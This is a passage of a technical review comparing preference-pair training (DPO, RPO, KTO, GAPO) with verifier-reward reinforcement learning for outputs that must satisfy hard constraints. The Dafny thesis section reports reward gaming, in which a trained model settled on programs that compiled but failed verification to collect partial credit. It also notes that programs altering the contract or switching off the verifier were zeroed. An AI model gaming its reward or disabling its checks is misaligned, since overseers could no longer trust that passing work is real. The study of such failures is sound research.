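The simplest precaution is to discard any prompt that doesn't yield both a pass and a fail. *Q-Reflector* (2026) describes this for a model that judges whether an action in a graphical interface worked, based on screenshots taken before and after it. The researchers sampled five responses per example and paired a chosen response that gave the correct verdict with a rejected one that gave the wrong verdict. They obtained 559 pairs from 880 examples. Each example could supply up to two pairs, so at least 321 examples (36%) supplied none.

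The discarded prompts include those that the model always fails, so it learns mostly about tasks it can already do some of the time. Xu and colleagues filled this gap with human-written solutions for programming problems, as Pang and colleagues did for maths, but that works only where somebody has written a correct solution.

The filter in *Q-Reflector* required a correct verdict and a complete, well-formed answer, but not a sound explanation, so a chosen output could reach the right verdict for a wrong reason.

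### Reversing the unmet constraints

Reverse Preference Optimization (RPO) keeps the imperfect responses and changes the prompt. Huang and colleagues observe that a response that breaks a clear constraint satisfies the opposite one. For example, a text that is too long for "fewer than 200 words" satisfies "at least 200 words".

Suppose a prompt asks for a reply in Spanish, in fewer than 100 words and without a greeting. One response is in Spanish, has 80 words and opens with "Hola". Another is in English, has 150 words and has no greeting. The usual practice is to prefer the response that meets more constraints, which here is the Spanish one. But both responses fail, and only the rejected one omits the greeting, so training on the pair also teaches the model to add unwanted greetings.

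RPO builds its pairs as follows:

1. The model under training writes five responses to the prompt.
2. A judge model checks each response against each constraint. It repeats the constraint, explains its reasoning and only then gives a verdict.
3. The developer takes any two responses that differ on at least one constraint, even if they meet the same number.
4. A language model rewrites the prompt so that every constraint the chosen response broke becomes its opposite. For the Spanish reply, "without a greeting" becomes "with a greeting". The Spanish reply now meets all three constraints and the English one none.
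5. The two responses swap roles. For the English reply, the new prompt asks for at least 100 words in a language other than Spanish, without a greeting. The English reply now meets all three constraints and the Spanish one none.

The loss is DPO's with an extra margin. If $x'$ is the rewritten prompt and $g$ the number of constraints on which the two responses differ, the loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x', y_w) - s_\theta(x', y_l) - \gamma g\big)$$

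Huang and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.05$, so a pair that differs on three constraints needs an additional lead of 0.15. In the notation for hard constraints, every pair now has $v(x', y_w) = 1$ and $v(x', y_l) = 0$, so no pairs remain in which both outputs are invalid.

The main test was SysBench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations in which the model has to follow several standing instructions. The strictest measure for a single turn is the share of instructions for which the response met every constraint:

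| Model | Before training | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 66.7% | 71.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.1% | 75.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.2% | 79.2% | 81.0% |

RPO beat DPO on all four models, by 2 to 7 points. On Multi-IF, a benchmark less like the training data, DPO left the 8-billion-parameter Llama's average accuracy almost unchanged at 66.7%, while RPO raised it to 69.2%. The gains are useful, but 18% to 33% of the SysBench responses still broke at least one constraint.

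RPO produces more pairs from the same responses, 20,000 compared with DPO's 5,000 in the main experiment. It still led when both methods used 5,000 pairs, with the 8-billion-parameter model scoring 70.9% with RPO and 66.7% with DPO, so the extra pairs don't explain its lead. The two methods differ in their loss as well as their pairs, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reversing the constraints. In a separate test, training on pairs that differed on only one constraint gave 67.7%, compared with about 70% for pairs with wider gaps. Huang and colleagues suggest that an occasional error by the judge does less damage when the gap is wide.

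For the invoice, RPO would keep C over D but change the request to ask for the sale as JSON without the last brace. C is the right answer to that request, so training on it no longer teaches the model that C is a good answer to the shop assistant. It doesn't teach the model to close the brace either. If every sampled response breaks a constraint, they all meet the reversed one, so the pairs contain no response that meets the original constraint and no difference between responses on that constraint. RPO can teach the model to close the brace only if at least one sampled response does so.

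Reversal also requires a constraint whose opposite is informative. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some constraints can't be reversed. "Fewer than 200 words" is about as specific as "at least 200 words", and a model that learns to follow either one has learned something about counting words. But the opposite of "passes all the tests" is "fails at least one", which almost any text satisfies, so a model could follow that instruction perfectly without learning how to write a working program.

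## Head-to-head experiments: preference pairs against verifier rewards

A developer who has a verifier can use its results directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, without turning them into preference pairs. Researchers have trained the same model both ways, and the verifier reward usually produced fewer failures. But the two kinds of training also differed in several other ways, some of which probably mattered more than the choice between pairs and rewards.

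### How training on a verifier reward works

Many current methods are variants of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One training step goes like this:

1. The model samples a group of $N$ outputs for one prompt.
2. The verifier checks each output, which earns a reward $R_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward. The difference is the output's advantage, $A_i$.
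4. The update raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

With $g_i$ for the gradient of the log-probability of output $y_i$, as in the analysis of a DPO step, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\, g_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

PPO typically trains a second network to predict the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. GRPO also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, though some later versions don't. Both methods usually take several gradient steps on each batch of outputs and limit how far any output's probability can move before the model samples again.

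If the group is the four invoices A, B, C and D, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the advantages are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The update penalizes C, the file with the missing brace, as heavily as D, the English sentence.

Under a pass/fail reward, a failing output's advantage is zero minus the group mean, so it is never positive. But whenever DPO trains on a pair like C over D, it directly reinforces C, even though C fails.

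### A group is a set of pairs

The verifier reward is also a relative signal. Adding 5 to every reward in a group adds 5 to the mean and leaves the advantages unchanged, just as adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the preferences unchanged. In fact, the group update can be written as a sum over pairs of outputs:

$$\sum_{i} A_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i<j} (R_i - R_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

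Expanding the right-hand side gives $\sum_i R_i g_i$ minus the mean reward times $\sum_i g_i$, which equals the left-hand side.

The four invoices form six pairs. A and B have equal rewards, as do C and D, so those two pairs contribute nothing. The other four contribute equally. The verifier's absolute label matters because it removes the pairs that carry no information about validity.

With a group of two, one pass and one fail, the reinforcement learning update is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta(g_w - g_l)$. A DPO step on the same pair is $\eta\beta\sigma(-z)(g_w - g_l)$, which points in the same direction. DPO reduces a pair's weight as the model moves away from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning keeps the weight fixed, but such pairs become rarer as the model stops producing failures.

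### Groups that teach nothing

If all four outputs fail, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all four pass. A model that passes a prompt with probability $p$ produces a group with at least one pass and one fail with probability $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$:

| Pass rate on the prompt | Group of 2 | Group of 4 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
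| 50% | 50% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 18% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 15% |

Difficult prompts therefore cause trouble for both kinds of training. With human preference labels, most samples from a difficult prompt would end up in pairs where both responses are invalid. Training with a verifier reward makes no use of those samples, so the computation that produced them is wasted.

The waste can be large. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems with ten responses per problem. Under a pass/fail reward, all ten responses typically received the same reward for 60% to 70% of the problems.

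### Partial credit

Programming problems usually come with many tests, so an obvious remedy is to reward a program for the share it passes. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 40% and 0% of the tests. The mean reward is 0.15, and the advantages are −0.15, 0.05, 0.25 and −0.15. The group now produces an update, but it reinforces the second and third programs even though all four are invalid. Partial credit thus brings back pairwise comparisons between invalid programs, such as C over D.

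A valid program in the group doesn't prevent this. With rewards of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, the program that fails a tenth of its tests has an advantage of 0.425, not far below the valid program's 0.525.

As with training on wrong answers, the effect depends on whether the better of two failed outputs is a step towards a valid one. Wang and colleagues argue that rewarding the unweighted share of tests passed often steers training in the wrong direction, because most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in TACO, their training set, Qwen3-8B already passed more than 90% of the tests at a rate of over 80% each. The reward therefore mostly measures performance on easy tests.

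Suppose a problem has nine easy tests and one hard one. Program P passes only the easy tests, while program Q passes the hard test but fails three easy ones. By the fraction of tests passed, P scores 0.9 and Q scores 0.7, even though Q solves the part the model still has to learn. VeRPO, a method from Wang and colleagues, corrects for this by dividing each test's weight by the estimated number of tests with a similar pass rate. Together, the nine easy tests then count about as much as the hard one, so P scores about 1 and Q about 1.67. VeRPO also gives extra weight to tests the model rarely passes and adds the ordinary pass/fail reward.

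They compared the rewards in a setting where the model could make up to four attempts at each problem and saw the test results after each one. The scores are the percentage of problems solved:

| Reward | HumanEval-Plus | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail only | 91.2 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Share of tests passed | 91.7 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Reweighted partial credit only | 92.3 | 31.1 | 37.6 |
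| Reweighted partial credit and pass/fail | 93.1 | 33.1 | 40.4 |

Rewarding the raw share of passed tests did worse than pass/fail on the two harder benchmarks, even though it left far fewer groups without a signal. With reweighting, it did better than pass/fail. Partial credit explains only part of the 8.8-point gain on Codeforces. When Wang and colleagues removed it from their full method, the score was still 34.7, so about 3 points must come from other changes, such as a discount on solutions that need more attempts. With only one attempt per problem, the average advantage over pass/fail was 1.3 points.

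### Partial credit for programs that only build

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a contract, which lists what a function may assume and what it must deliver, and the verifier tries to prove that the code fulfils it. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny problems. A program earned 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if the compiler accepted it but it failed verification, and 0 otherwise. A program that changed the contract or switched off the verifier also earned 0.

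GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, which removes their scale, so even a reward of 0.1 for a program that builds without verifying can do harm. If one program in a group of eight earns this reward and the rest earn nothing, the mean is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is 0.033, which gives the program that builds an advantage of 2.65. It would have received the same advantage if it had passed verification and earned 1. When no program in a group verifies, the update therefore reinforces a lone program that merely builds as strongly as it would a lone verified program.

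Tan found the model settling on templates that built but didn't verify. The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Since that average includes partial credit, between 53% and 58% of the programs verified at the peak. Some of those successes were trivial because the contracts were so weak that returning a constant satisfied them. After Tan filtered out such problems, the average reward on a new held-out set peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of training.

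A later run used a 30-billion-parameter model, which could make up to four attempts per problem and saw the verifier's error messages between attempts. The thesis abstract reports that the verified pass rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, but 9.7% appears to be the smaller model's final average reward. For the larger model alone, the share of problems solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. By the end of the run, about 67% of individual attempts built and about 10% passed verification.

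Partial credit may have been worthwhile there. At the start, around 70% of attempts were not in the required format, so the model had to learn the format before it could learn to write correct files.

### cadrille: the same model trained both ways

The clearest comparison for a hard constraint comes from computer-aided design. *cadrille* (Kolodiazhnyi, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write a Python program that rebuilds an object as an editable solid. The model receives four images of the object, a cloud of 256 points on its surface, or a text description. A program is invalid if running it doesn't produce a valid CAD model.

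They began with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles text and images, and fine-tuned it on about a million computer-generated CAD programs. They then continued training in two ways, both using images of human-designed parts from two datasets, DeepCAD and Fusion360. This stage needed only the shapes of the parts and no example programs. The reward for a program $\tau$ was

$$R(\tau) = 10 \times \mathrm{IoU}(\tau) - \begin{cases} 10 & \text{if } \tau \text{ is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if it is valid} \end{cases}$$

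IoU, or intersection over union, is the volume that the two shapes share divided by the volume that they cover together. A perfect copy scores 10, a valid solid in entirely the wrong place scores 0, and every invalid program scores −10. Only valid programs can get partial credit, and even the worst of them scores 10 points more than an invalid one.

For DPO, the fine-tuned model generated five programs for each object. At each training step, the researchers picked two of the five at random and labeled the one with the higher reward as preferred. After ten passes through the data, they replaced the reference policy with the current model and trained for ten more passes.

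The other method, Dr. CPPO, is a variant of GRPO that leaves out the reference policy and the division by the standard deviation. For each object, the current model generates 16 new programs, and the update uses the four whose advantages are furthest from zero.

The test objects came from DeepCAD, from Fusion360 and from CC3D, a set of noisy scans of real objects that played no part in training. The table gives the percentage of invalid programs:

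| Input and training | DeepCAD | Fusion360 | CC3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, supervised only | 1.5 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| Images, then DPO | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Images, then online reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Point clouds, supervised only | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Point clouds, then DPO | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Point clouds, then online reinforcement learning | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

DPO cut the invalidity rate by about half or more in five of the six cases. In the sixth, DeepCAD from images, the rate rose by about 24 programs out of 8,046, which could be chance. Online reinforcement learning nearly eliminated invalid programs in all six cases, even from point clouds, although both methods had trained only on images.

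The 0.0% failure rates are rounded, so the DeepCAD result could include up to four failures. On Fusion360, which has 1,725 test objects, 0.0% means there were no failures, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.17% at the 95% confidence level. This is statistical enforcement, which doesn't guarantee that the next object will pass.

A valid program can also build the wrong part. On CC3D with image inputs, average overlap with the true shape was 56.1% after supervised training, 56.0% after DPO and 65.0% after online reinforcement learning. The model trained with online reinforcement learning almost always produced a solid that a CAD program could open, but on average the solid fell well short of matching the true shape.

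### What happened to pairs with equal rewards

Two invalid programs both earn −10, so neither has the higher reward. Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues don't specify what their DPO training did with such a pair. If the software broke ties arbitrarily, it would have taught the model to prefer one invalid program to another. Readers may not be able to check the code either, because Joglekar, Regmi and colleagues (2026), in *Ortho2CAD*, couldn't find a public implementation of cadrille's reinforcement-learning stage.

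Such ties were probably too rare to explain DPO's results. The share of pairs with two invalid outputs can't exceed the overall share of invalid outputs, even if the model always fails on some objects and never on others. The researchers concentrated on harder objects, keeping about 50,000 of DeepCAD's roughly 160,000. But even if all the invalid outputs came from those 50,000, an overall invalidity rate of 1.5% would rise to only about 5% among them.

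The scarcity of useful pairs looks like a bigger problem. At an invalidity rate of 1.5%, only about 3% of random pairs contain one valid and one invalid program. Nearly all the others compare two valid programs, so they train shape accuracy. DPO also ignores the size of the reward gap, so it gives a pair with one valid and one invalid program no more weight than a pair with overlaps of 87% and 86%.

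Online reinforcement learning treats the same failure differently. Suppose 15 of the 16 programs in a group have 86% overlap and the last one is invalid. The mean reward is 7.4, so each valid program has an advantage of about 1.2 and the invalid one about −17.4. Since the update keeps only the four most extreme programs, it always includes the invalid one. If 1.5% of programs are invalid, as before, about one group in five contains at least one.

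### What else differed

The two methods also differed in ways that have little to do with pairs and rewards:

| | DPO | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Programs per object | 5, written before training | 16 new ones per pass, about 320 in all |
| Reference policy | Yes, with $\beta = 0.3$ | None |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |

The results of online training depended heavily on the amount of data. When Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues limited it to roughly the 10,000 hardest objects, the invalidity rates from images were 1.0%, 2.6% and 6.3%. The rates on Fusion360 and CC3D were higher than those of DPO with the full set. With about 21,000 objects, the rates were 0.7%, 0.9% and 4.0%, and only the full set of about 53,000 brought them close to zero.

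Kolodiazhnyi and colleagues blame DPO's shortfall on the fixed samples, and argue that DPO can do no better than the best program already written for an object. This is too strong as a general rule, since Yao and colleagues' model found more shortest routes after training on pairs that contained none. Writing more programs in advance didn't seem to help much. Average overlap on DeepCAD was 86.1% before DPO, and after it was 77.3% with two programs per object, 86.2% with three and 86.9% with five. But all of those programs came from the model before training, so none of them showed the mistakes it made later.

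Adding DeepCAD's own example programs to the supervised training data cut the invalidity rate for image inputs on DeepCAD to 0.6%, compared with 1.8% for DPO. Shape accuracy fell slightly, and DPO had fewer failures on the other two test sets. A developer with valid examples from the right domain may therefore get more valid outputs by training the model to imitate them than by training it on comparisons of its own attempts.

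### APPS and CodeContests

An older comparison on programming contests did much to give DPO a poor reputation for pass/fail work. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models from 2023 on APPS and CodeContests, two collections of problems with tests. For PPO, they gave a program a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

On CodeContests, plain DPO used preference pairs built from the correct and incorrect programs in the dataset. Iterated DPO used pairs built from the model's own programs, labeled correct or incorrect by running the tests.

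The APPS figures below are the percentage of problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, and ten of them were run on the hidden tests after a check against the public tests.

| | Supervised | Plain DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, introductory, 7B model | 30.0 | not tested | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| APPS, introductory, 13B model | 33.7 | not tested | 33.0 | 36.4 |
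| APPS, introductory, 34B model | 38.6 | not tested | 34.2 | 44.4 |
| APPS, competition level, 34B model | 3.9 | not tested | 3.7 | 9.1 |
| CodeContests, test set, 34B model | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 22.4 |

After one pass through the CodeContests pairs, the plain DPO model solved no problems and often wrote meaningless fragments of code. Likelihood displacement is a more plausible explanation than wrong labels, which can't be the main reason because tests had sorted the programs into passing and failing.

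Iterated DPO avoided total collapse but never beat the supervised model. However, the comparison between fresh and fixed data is confounded, because on hard APPS problems many pairs must have consisted of a human-written solution from the dataset and one of the model's own programs. The model can lower the loss on such a pair by learning differences in style that are unrelated to correctness.

PPO also needed careful tuning. With an ordinary batch size of 64 and none of the team's improvements, it lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought the score back to 38.1%, a larger batch raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the model raised it to 44.4%. At 7 billion parameters, even the improved PPO was slightly worse than supervised training. These results show that DPO can fail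 badly on code, but that untuned PPO with a verifier reward can also make a model much worse.

### Where DPO on verified pairs has helped

In other experiments, training on preference pairs did raise pass rates. Pang and colleagues' DPO model gained 6 points on grade-school maths, or 17 with an added likelihood term. *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports clear gains for code models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks.

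A more recent example, *DIARC* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2026), uses ARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. *DIARC* paired each correct grid with a similar but incorrect one. Some incorrect grids were copies of the correct grid, either shifted by 10% or 30% or with noise scattered over them. Others came from running a program for the puzzle with part of its rule reversed.

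Over three models and six benchmarks, DPO on these pairs raised accuracy by an average of 2.5 points. That figure is somewhat generous because it is based on the best kind of alteration for each model and benchmark. The four kinds that altered the grid directly produced average gains between 1.7 and 2.0 points. The test sets were also small. Qwen3-4B's improvement on ARC-AGI-1, from 96.25% to 97.00%, is three puzzles out of 400.

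Most of the benefit depended on an elaborate system around the model, which trains further on each puzzle, searches through many candidate answers and picks one by its score. Without that system, accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 hardly moved:

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.37% | 12.62% |
| Minitron-8B | 17.12% | 17.37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.50% | 23.50% |

In the full system, slightly more than half of the net gain came from picking correct candidates more often, and the rest came from generating more of them. Preference pairs of this kind seem to be good at teaching a model to recognise valid outputs, which helps when it can generate many and choose one. They did little to make a single answer more likely to be valid.

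### Pairs or rewards, fixed or fresh data

The large gaps in these experiments all come from comparing DPO on largely fixed data with reinforcement learning on fresh data. To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of fresh data, researchers have to run DPO online. At each step, the current model writes new outputs, the verifier checks them, and DPO trains on pairs of one passing and one failing output.

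Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), using maths problems with checkable answers and open-ended instructions. Semi-online DPO only periodically updates the model that generates the training outputs. Online and semi-online DPO performed about as well as GRPO, and all three clearly beat offline DPO, so the deciding factor was whether the training outputs came from a recent version of the model.

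*It Takes Two: Your GRPO Is Secretly DPO* (2025) reduces GRPO's group to two outputs, so each update compares one pair, and reports accuracy similar to that of groups of 16. This can work because GRPO's update for a larger group can be written as a sum over pairs. Small groups produce more ties on difficult prompts, but a developer can use the saved computation for more prompts.

Fresh data matters for validity because training changes the mistakes a model makes. Suppose the invoice model learns to close its braces but starts adding one too many. If that error appeared in 0.1% of the original outputs, a fixed dataset may contain no example of it, in which case DPO will do nothing to stop it from spreading. With online training, once the error reaches 10% of outputs, 81% of groups of 16 outputs contain at least one example. The verifier rejects these examples, and the updates make the error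 less common.

The pairwise form of the loss probably doesn't explain DPO's weaker results in the head-to-head experiments. Pairwise training can be competitive when a verifier chooses the pairs and keeps checking new outputs. Human preference labels provide neither. The evidence for parity comes mostly from maths accuracy, where a good model may still fail a large share of problems, so it doesn't establish that online DPO would match cadrille's reinforcement learning at failure rates of 0.1%.

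### Why the last failures are slow to go

Fresh sampling is less effective when failures are very rare, because the model can learn only from failures it produces. If 0.1% of samples are invalid, only 1.6% of groups of 16 contain at least one invalid sample, and the model learns nothing about validity from the other groups.

A simple model shows how much this slows training. Let a single adjustable score $s$ control the pass rate, so that $p = \sigma(s)$, and write $q = 1 - p$ for the invalidity rate. With a reward of 1 or 0, the average update to $s$ is proportional to the slope of $p$, which is $pq$. The invalidity rate then changes as

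$$\frac{dq}{dt} = -(pq)^2 \approx -q^2 \quad \text{when } q \text{ is small}$$

The failure rate falls roughly as $q = 1/t$, with time measured in suitable units. Each tenfold cut therefore takes about ten times as many steps as the one before, so going from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many as going from 10% to 1%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't remove this slowdown. At such low rates, nearly every group of 16 that contains a failure contains exactly one, so the division just makes each update about four times as large. A larger penalty for invalid outputs also speeds up training but doesn't change this ratio.

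## Experiments that add an absolute label to preference training

When an annotator prefers C, the invoice with the missing brace, to D, the English sentence, the data doesn't record that both fail. Developers can add that information by letting annotators reject all the outputs, by labelling each output separately, or by training under a limit on violations. Each approach has been tested, but mostly on film reviews, instruction following and safety rather than on files and programs.

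### Letting annotators reject every output

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (Rho and Lee, 2025) adds an outside option to each comparison, so an annotator who sees C and D can pick C, pick D or reject both.

A label for ties would not replace an absolute label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained better reward models by using ties and grades such as "slightly better", but its loss still depends only on the difference between two scores, so it treats a tie between two valid files exactly like a tie between two broken ones.

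The outside option works because it has a score of its own. Rho and Lee start from a model of choice that economists use, in which the annotator's liking for each option is a fixed score $\tilde r$ plus random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the chance of picking output $y_i$ is

$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{\tilde r(x, y_i)}}{e^{t(x)} + \sum_j e^{\tilde r(x, y_j)}}$$

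Here $t(x)$ is the score of the outside option, which acts as the annotator's threshold for that prompt. Without it, and with two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Now divide the top and bottom by $e^{t(x)}$ and write $R(x, y) = \tilde r(x, y) - t(x)$:

$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{R(x, y_i)}}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x, y_j)}} \qquad\qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{R(x, y_j)}}$$

Dividing the first probability by the second gives $e^{R(x, y_i)}$, so the score is the logarithm of the ratio of how often annotators pick the output to how often they reject everything. A score above 0 means that they find the output acceptable more often than not.

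Suppose C scores −1 and D scores −3. Annotators reject both 71% of the time. If we add 4 to each score, they reject both only 4% of the time, so we can use the data to distinguish the two cases. Ordinary pairwise data would look the same in both cases, because annotators who have to pick one would choose C 88% of the time.

Training minimises the negative log probability of the annotator's choice. When the annotator rejects both C and D, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{R_C} + e^{R_D})$, which pushes both scores down.

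The outside option also links outputs that nobody has compared directly. If annotators compare A only with B, and C only with D, ordinary comparisons don't determine the gap in scores between the first pair and the second. With an outside option, annotators will mostly accept something from the first pair and reject both outputs in the second, which determines the gap. Knowing the gap can improve a policy trained on the scores, whereas fixing the zero point alone cannot, because the optimal policy doesn't depend on the zero point.

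### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested the method on IMDB film reviews with a simulated annotator. They fine-tuned a very small language model (270 million parameters) to write positive reviews, then had it write two continuations of the opening words of each of 12,000 negative reviews. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and a score above 0 counted as acceptable. To simulate the annotator's choice, they added noise to both scores and to the outside option's score of 0, then recorded which option scored highest. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

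To test it, they had the language model write 32 continuations per prompt and took the one that the reward model scored highest. The table compares the reward model's verdict on these winners with the sentiment classifier's:

| | Reward model: acceptable | Reward model: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment classifier: acceptable | 1,539 | 74 |
| Sentiment classifier: unacceptable | 210 | 177 |

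The reward model was right 86% of the time, but calling every continuation acceptable would have been right 81% of the time. It approved 54% of the unacceptable ones. In a variant with a threshold above 0, it approved only 16% of them but also turned away about a third of the acceptable ones. (The paper describes 1,000 test prompts, although the counts add up to 2,000.)

This was a hard test, partly because picking the highest score out of 32 tends to select outputs that the reward model overrates. The training labels were also very noisy, because the noise had a standard deviation of about 1.3 while the scores only ran from −1 to 1. The simulated annotator would accept one of two continuations 42% of the time even when both had the worst possible score. A compiler doesn't make such errors, so exact labels might give a much better classifier.

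However, the experiment doesn't compare the outside option with simpler ways to find the boundary. A developer might do just as well by training an ordinary reward model on pairs and using a few hundred pass/fail labels to choose a threshold, or by training a classifier on such labels from the start.

### Where the outside option falls short

The choice model assumes that the noise on each output is independent. Rho and Lee call this a tolerable approximation, but it is a poor one for hard constraints. If an invalid file scores −2, the model predicts that annotators who see it alone will reject it 88% of the time. If they see nine such files, it predicts that they will reject all nine only 45% of the time, because each file is another chance for the noise to exceed the threshold. An annotator who knows to look for the missing brace would reject every file, regardless of how many were shown.

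Discarding rejections can also easily shift or remove the zero point. Suppose annotators reject every response in 80% of comparisons, and the developer discards enough of those comparisons that they make up only half of the remaining data. Every score then rises by $\log 4$, or about 1.4, according to a formula that Rho and Lee quote from the literature on choice models. An output that annotators would accept only a quarter of the time would now get a positive score. Discarding all the rejections removes the zero point, as happened with HelpSteer2-Preference, a public dataset. Its annotators could mark that neither response was valid, but its developers treated those comparisons as bad data and removed them.

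Rho and Lee use the outside option only to train a reward model. Rho had found earlier that it doesn't carry over directly to DPO, and the algebra suggests why. DPO expresses a score as $s_\theta(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and substituting this for $R$ gives

$$P(\text{reject both}) = \frac{1}{1 + Z(x)^\beta \big(e^{s_\theta(x, y_1)} + e^{s_\theta(x, y_2)}\big)}$$

$Z(x)$ cancels in an ordinary comparison, but it remains in a comparison with the outside option and is impractical to compute. DPO needs little compute because it discards the absolute level of the scores, which is what the outside option measures.

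### Labelling each output on its own

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, does without pairs. Each training example is a prompt, one output and a label, desirable or undesirable. In the notation used for DPO, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D \big[1 - \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y) - z_0\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U \big[1 - \sigma\big(z_0 - s_\theta(x, y)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

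The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer compensate for having many more examples of one kind. The term $z_0$ is $\beta$ times an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted from the reference policy. It provides a zero point without requiring $Z(x)$, but that zero comes from the model's average drift rather than an annotator's threshold.

A verifier can supply the labels directly. C and D both fail, so both are undesirable, and KTO lowers the probability of each:

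| Outputs | DPO, if the first is preferred | KTO, with pass/fail labels |
|---|---|---|
| A (valid) and C (missing brace) | A up, C down | A up, C down |
| C and D (English sentence) | C up, D down | Both down |
| A and B (valid but clumsy) | A up, B down | Both up |

KTO thus stops reinforcing the better of two failures, but it also loses the preference for the well-made A over the clumsy B. It also learns from prompts where every sample fails, while GRPO with a pass/fail reward learns nothing from them.

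But the model learns only a limited amount there. If a model had a separate adjustable score for every output, lowering one output's score would spread its lost probability over all the others in proportion to their existing probabilities. On a prompt that the model fails 99% of the time, nearly all of that probability would go to other invalid outputs. The model needs a valid example or helpful generalisation to do better.

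Separate labels also don't avoid likelihood displacement. At the start of training, with equal weights, a KTO step on A and C moves the parameters in the direction $g_A - g_C$, as a DPO step does. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) uses correct and incorrect tool calls (structured requests to other software) that often differ in a single parameter value, and attributes DPO's failure to that similarity. In KTO's first step on such a pair, the two gradients would nearly cancel, as they do in DPO.

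Another weakness comes from the shape of KTO's loss. The push against an undesirable output is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1 - \sigma(u))$, where $u = s_\theta(x, y) - z_0$. It is strongest at $u = 0$ and weakens as $u$ moves away from zero in either direction. Suppose training has made each token of an invalid 200-token file 28% more probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $z_0$ near zero, $u$ is about 5, and the push is about one thirty-eighth of its maximum. KTO therefore barely penalizes an invalid file just when it has become far more probable. That is sensible when labels may be wrong, but not when a compiler produced them. Binary Classifier Optimization (Jung et al., 2024) instead uses the logarithmic loss of an ordinary classifier, and its push against such a file would stay near full strength.

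### GAPO: a classifier as the reward

*GAPO* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the pass/fail label into the reward model. Its training data keep the response fixed and change the request. In the invoice example, response A passes with the shop assistant's original request but fails when the request also demands a delivery date. This is the opposite of Reverse Preference Optimization, which rewrites prompts so that failing responses pass.

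The reward model reads a prompt and a response together and outputs a probability $\rho$ that they match. With $v = 1$ for a pass and $v = 0$ for a fail, its loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[v \log \rho + (1 - v)\log(1 - \rho)\big]$$

This fixes the zero point, because adding a constant to the underlying scores would change the probabilities and the loss. PPO then trains the language model to produce outputs with a high $\rho$.

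After this warm-up, Gu and colleagues alternate between updating the language model and updating the reward model. In the alternating phase they also show the reward model the language model's own outputs, all labelled 0, whether or not they meet the constraints. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce imitations while another learns to spot them. But it changes what the score means. If dataset responses and generated ones are equally common, the best possible classifier gives response $y$ to an acceptable prompt the score

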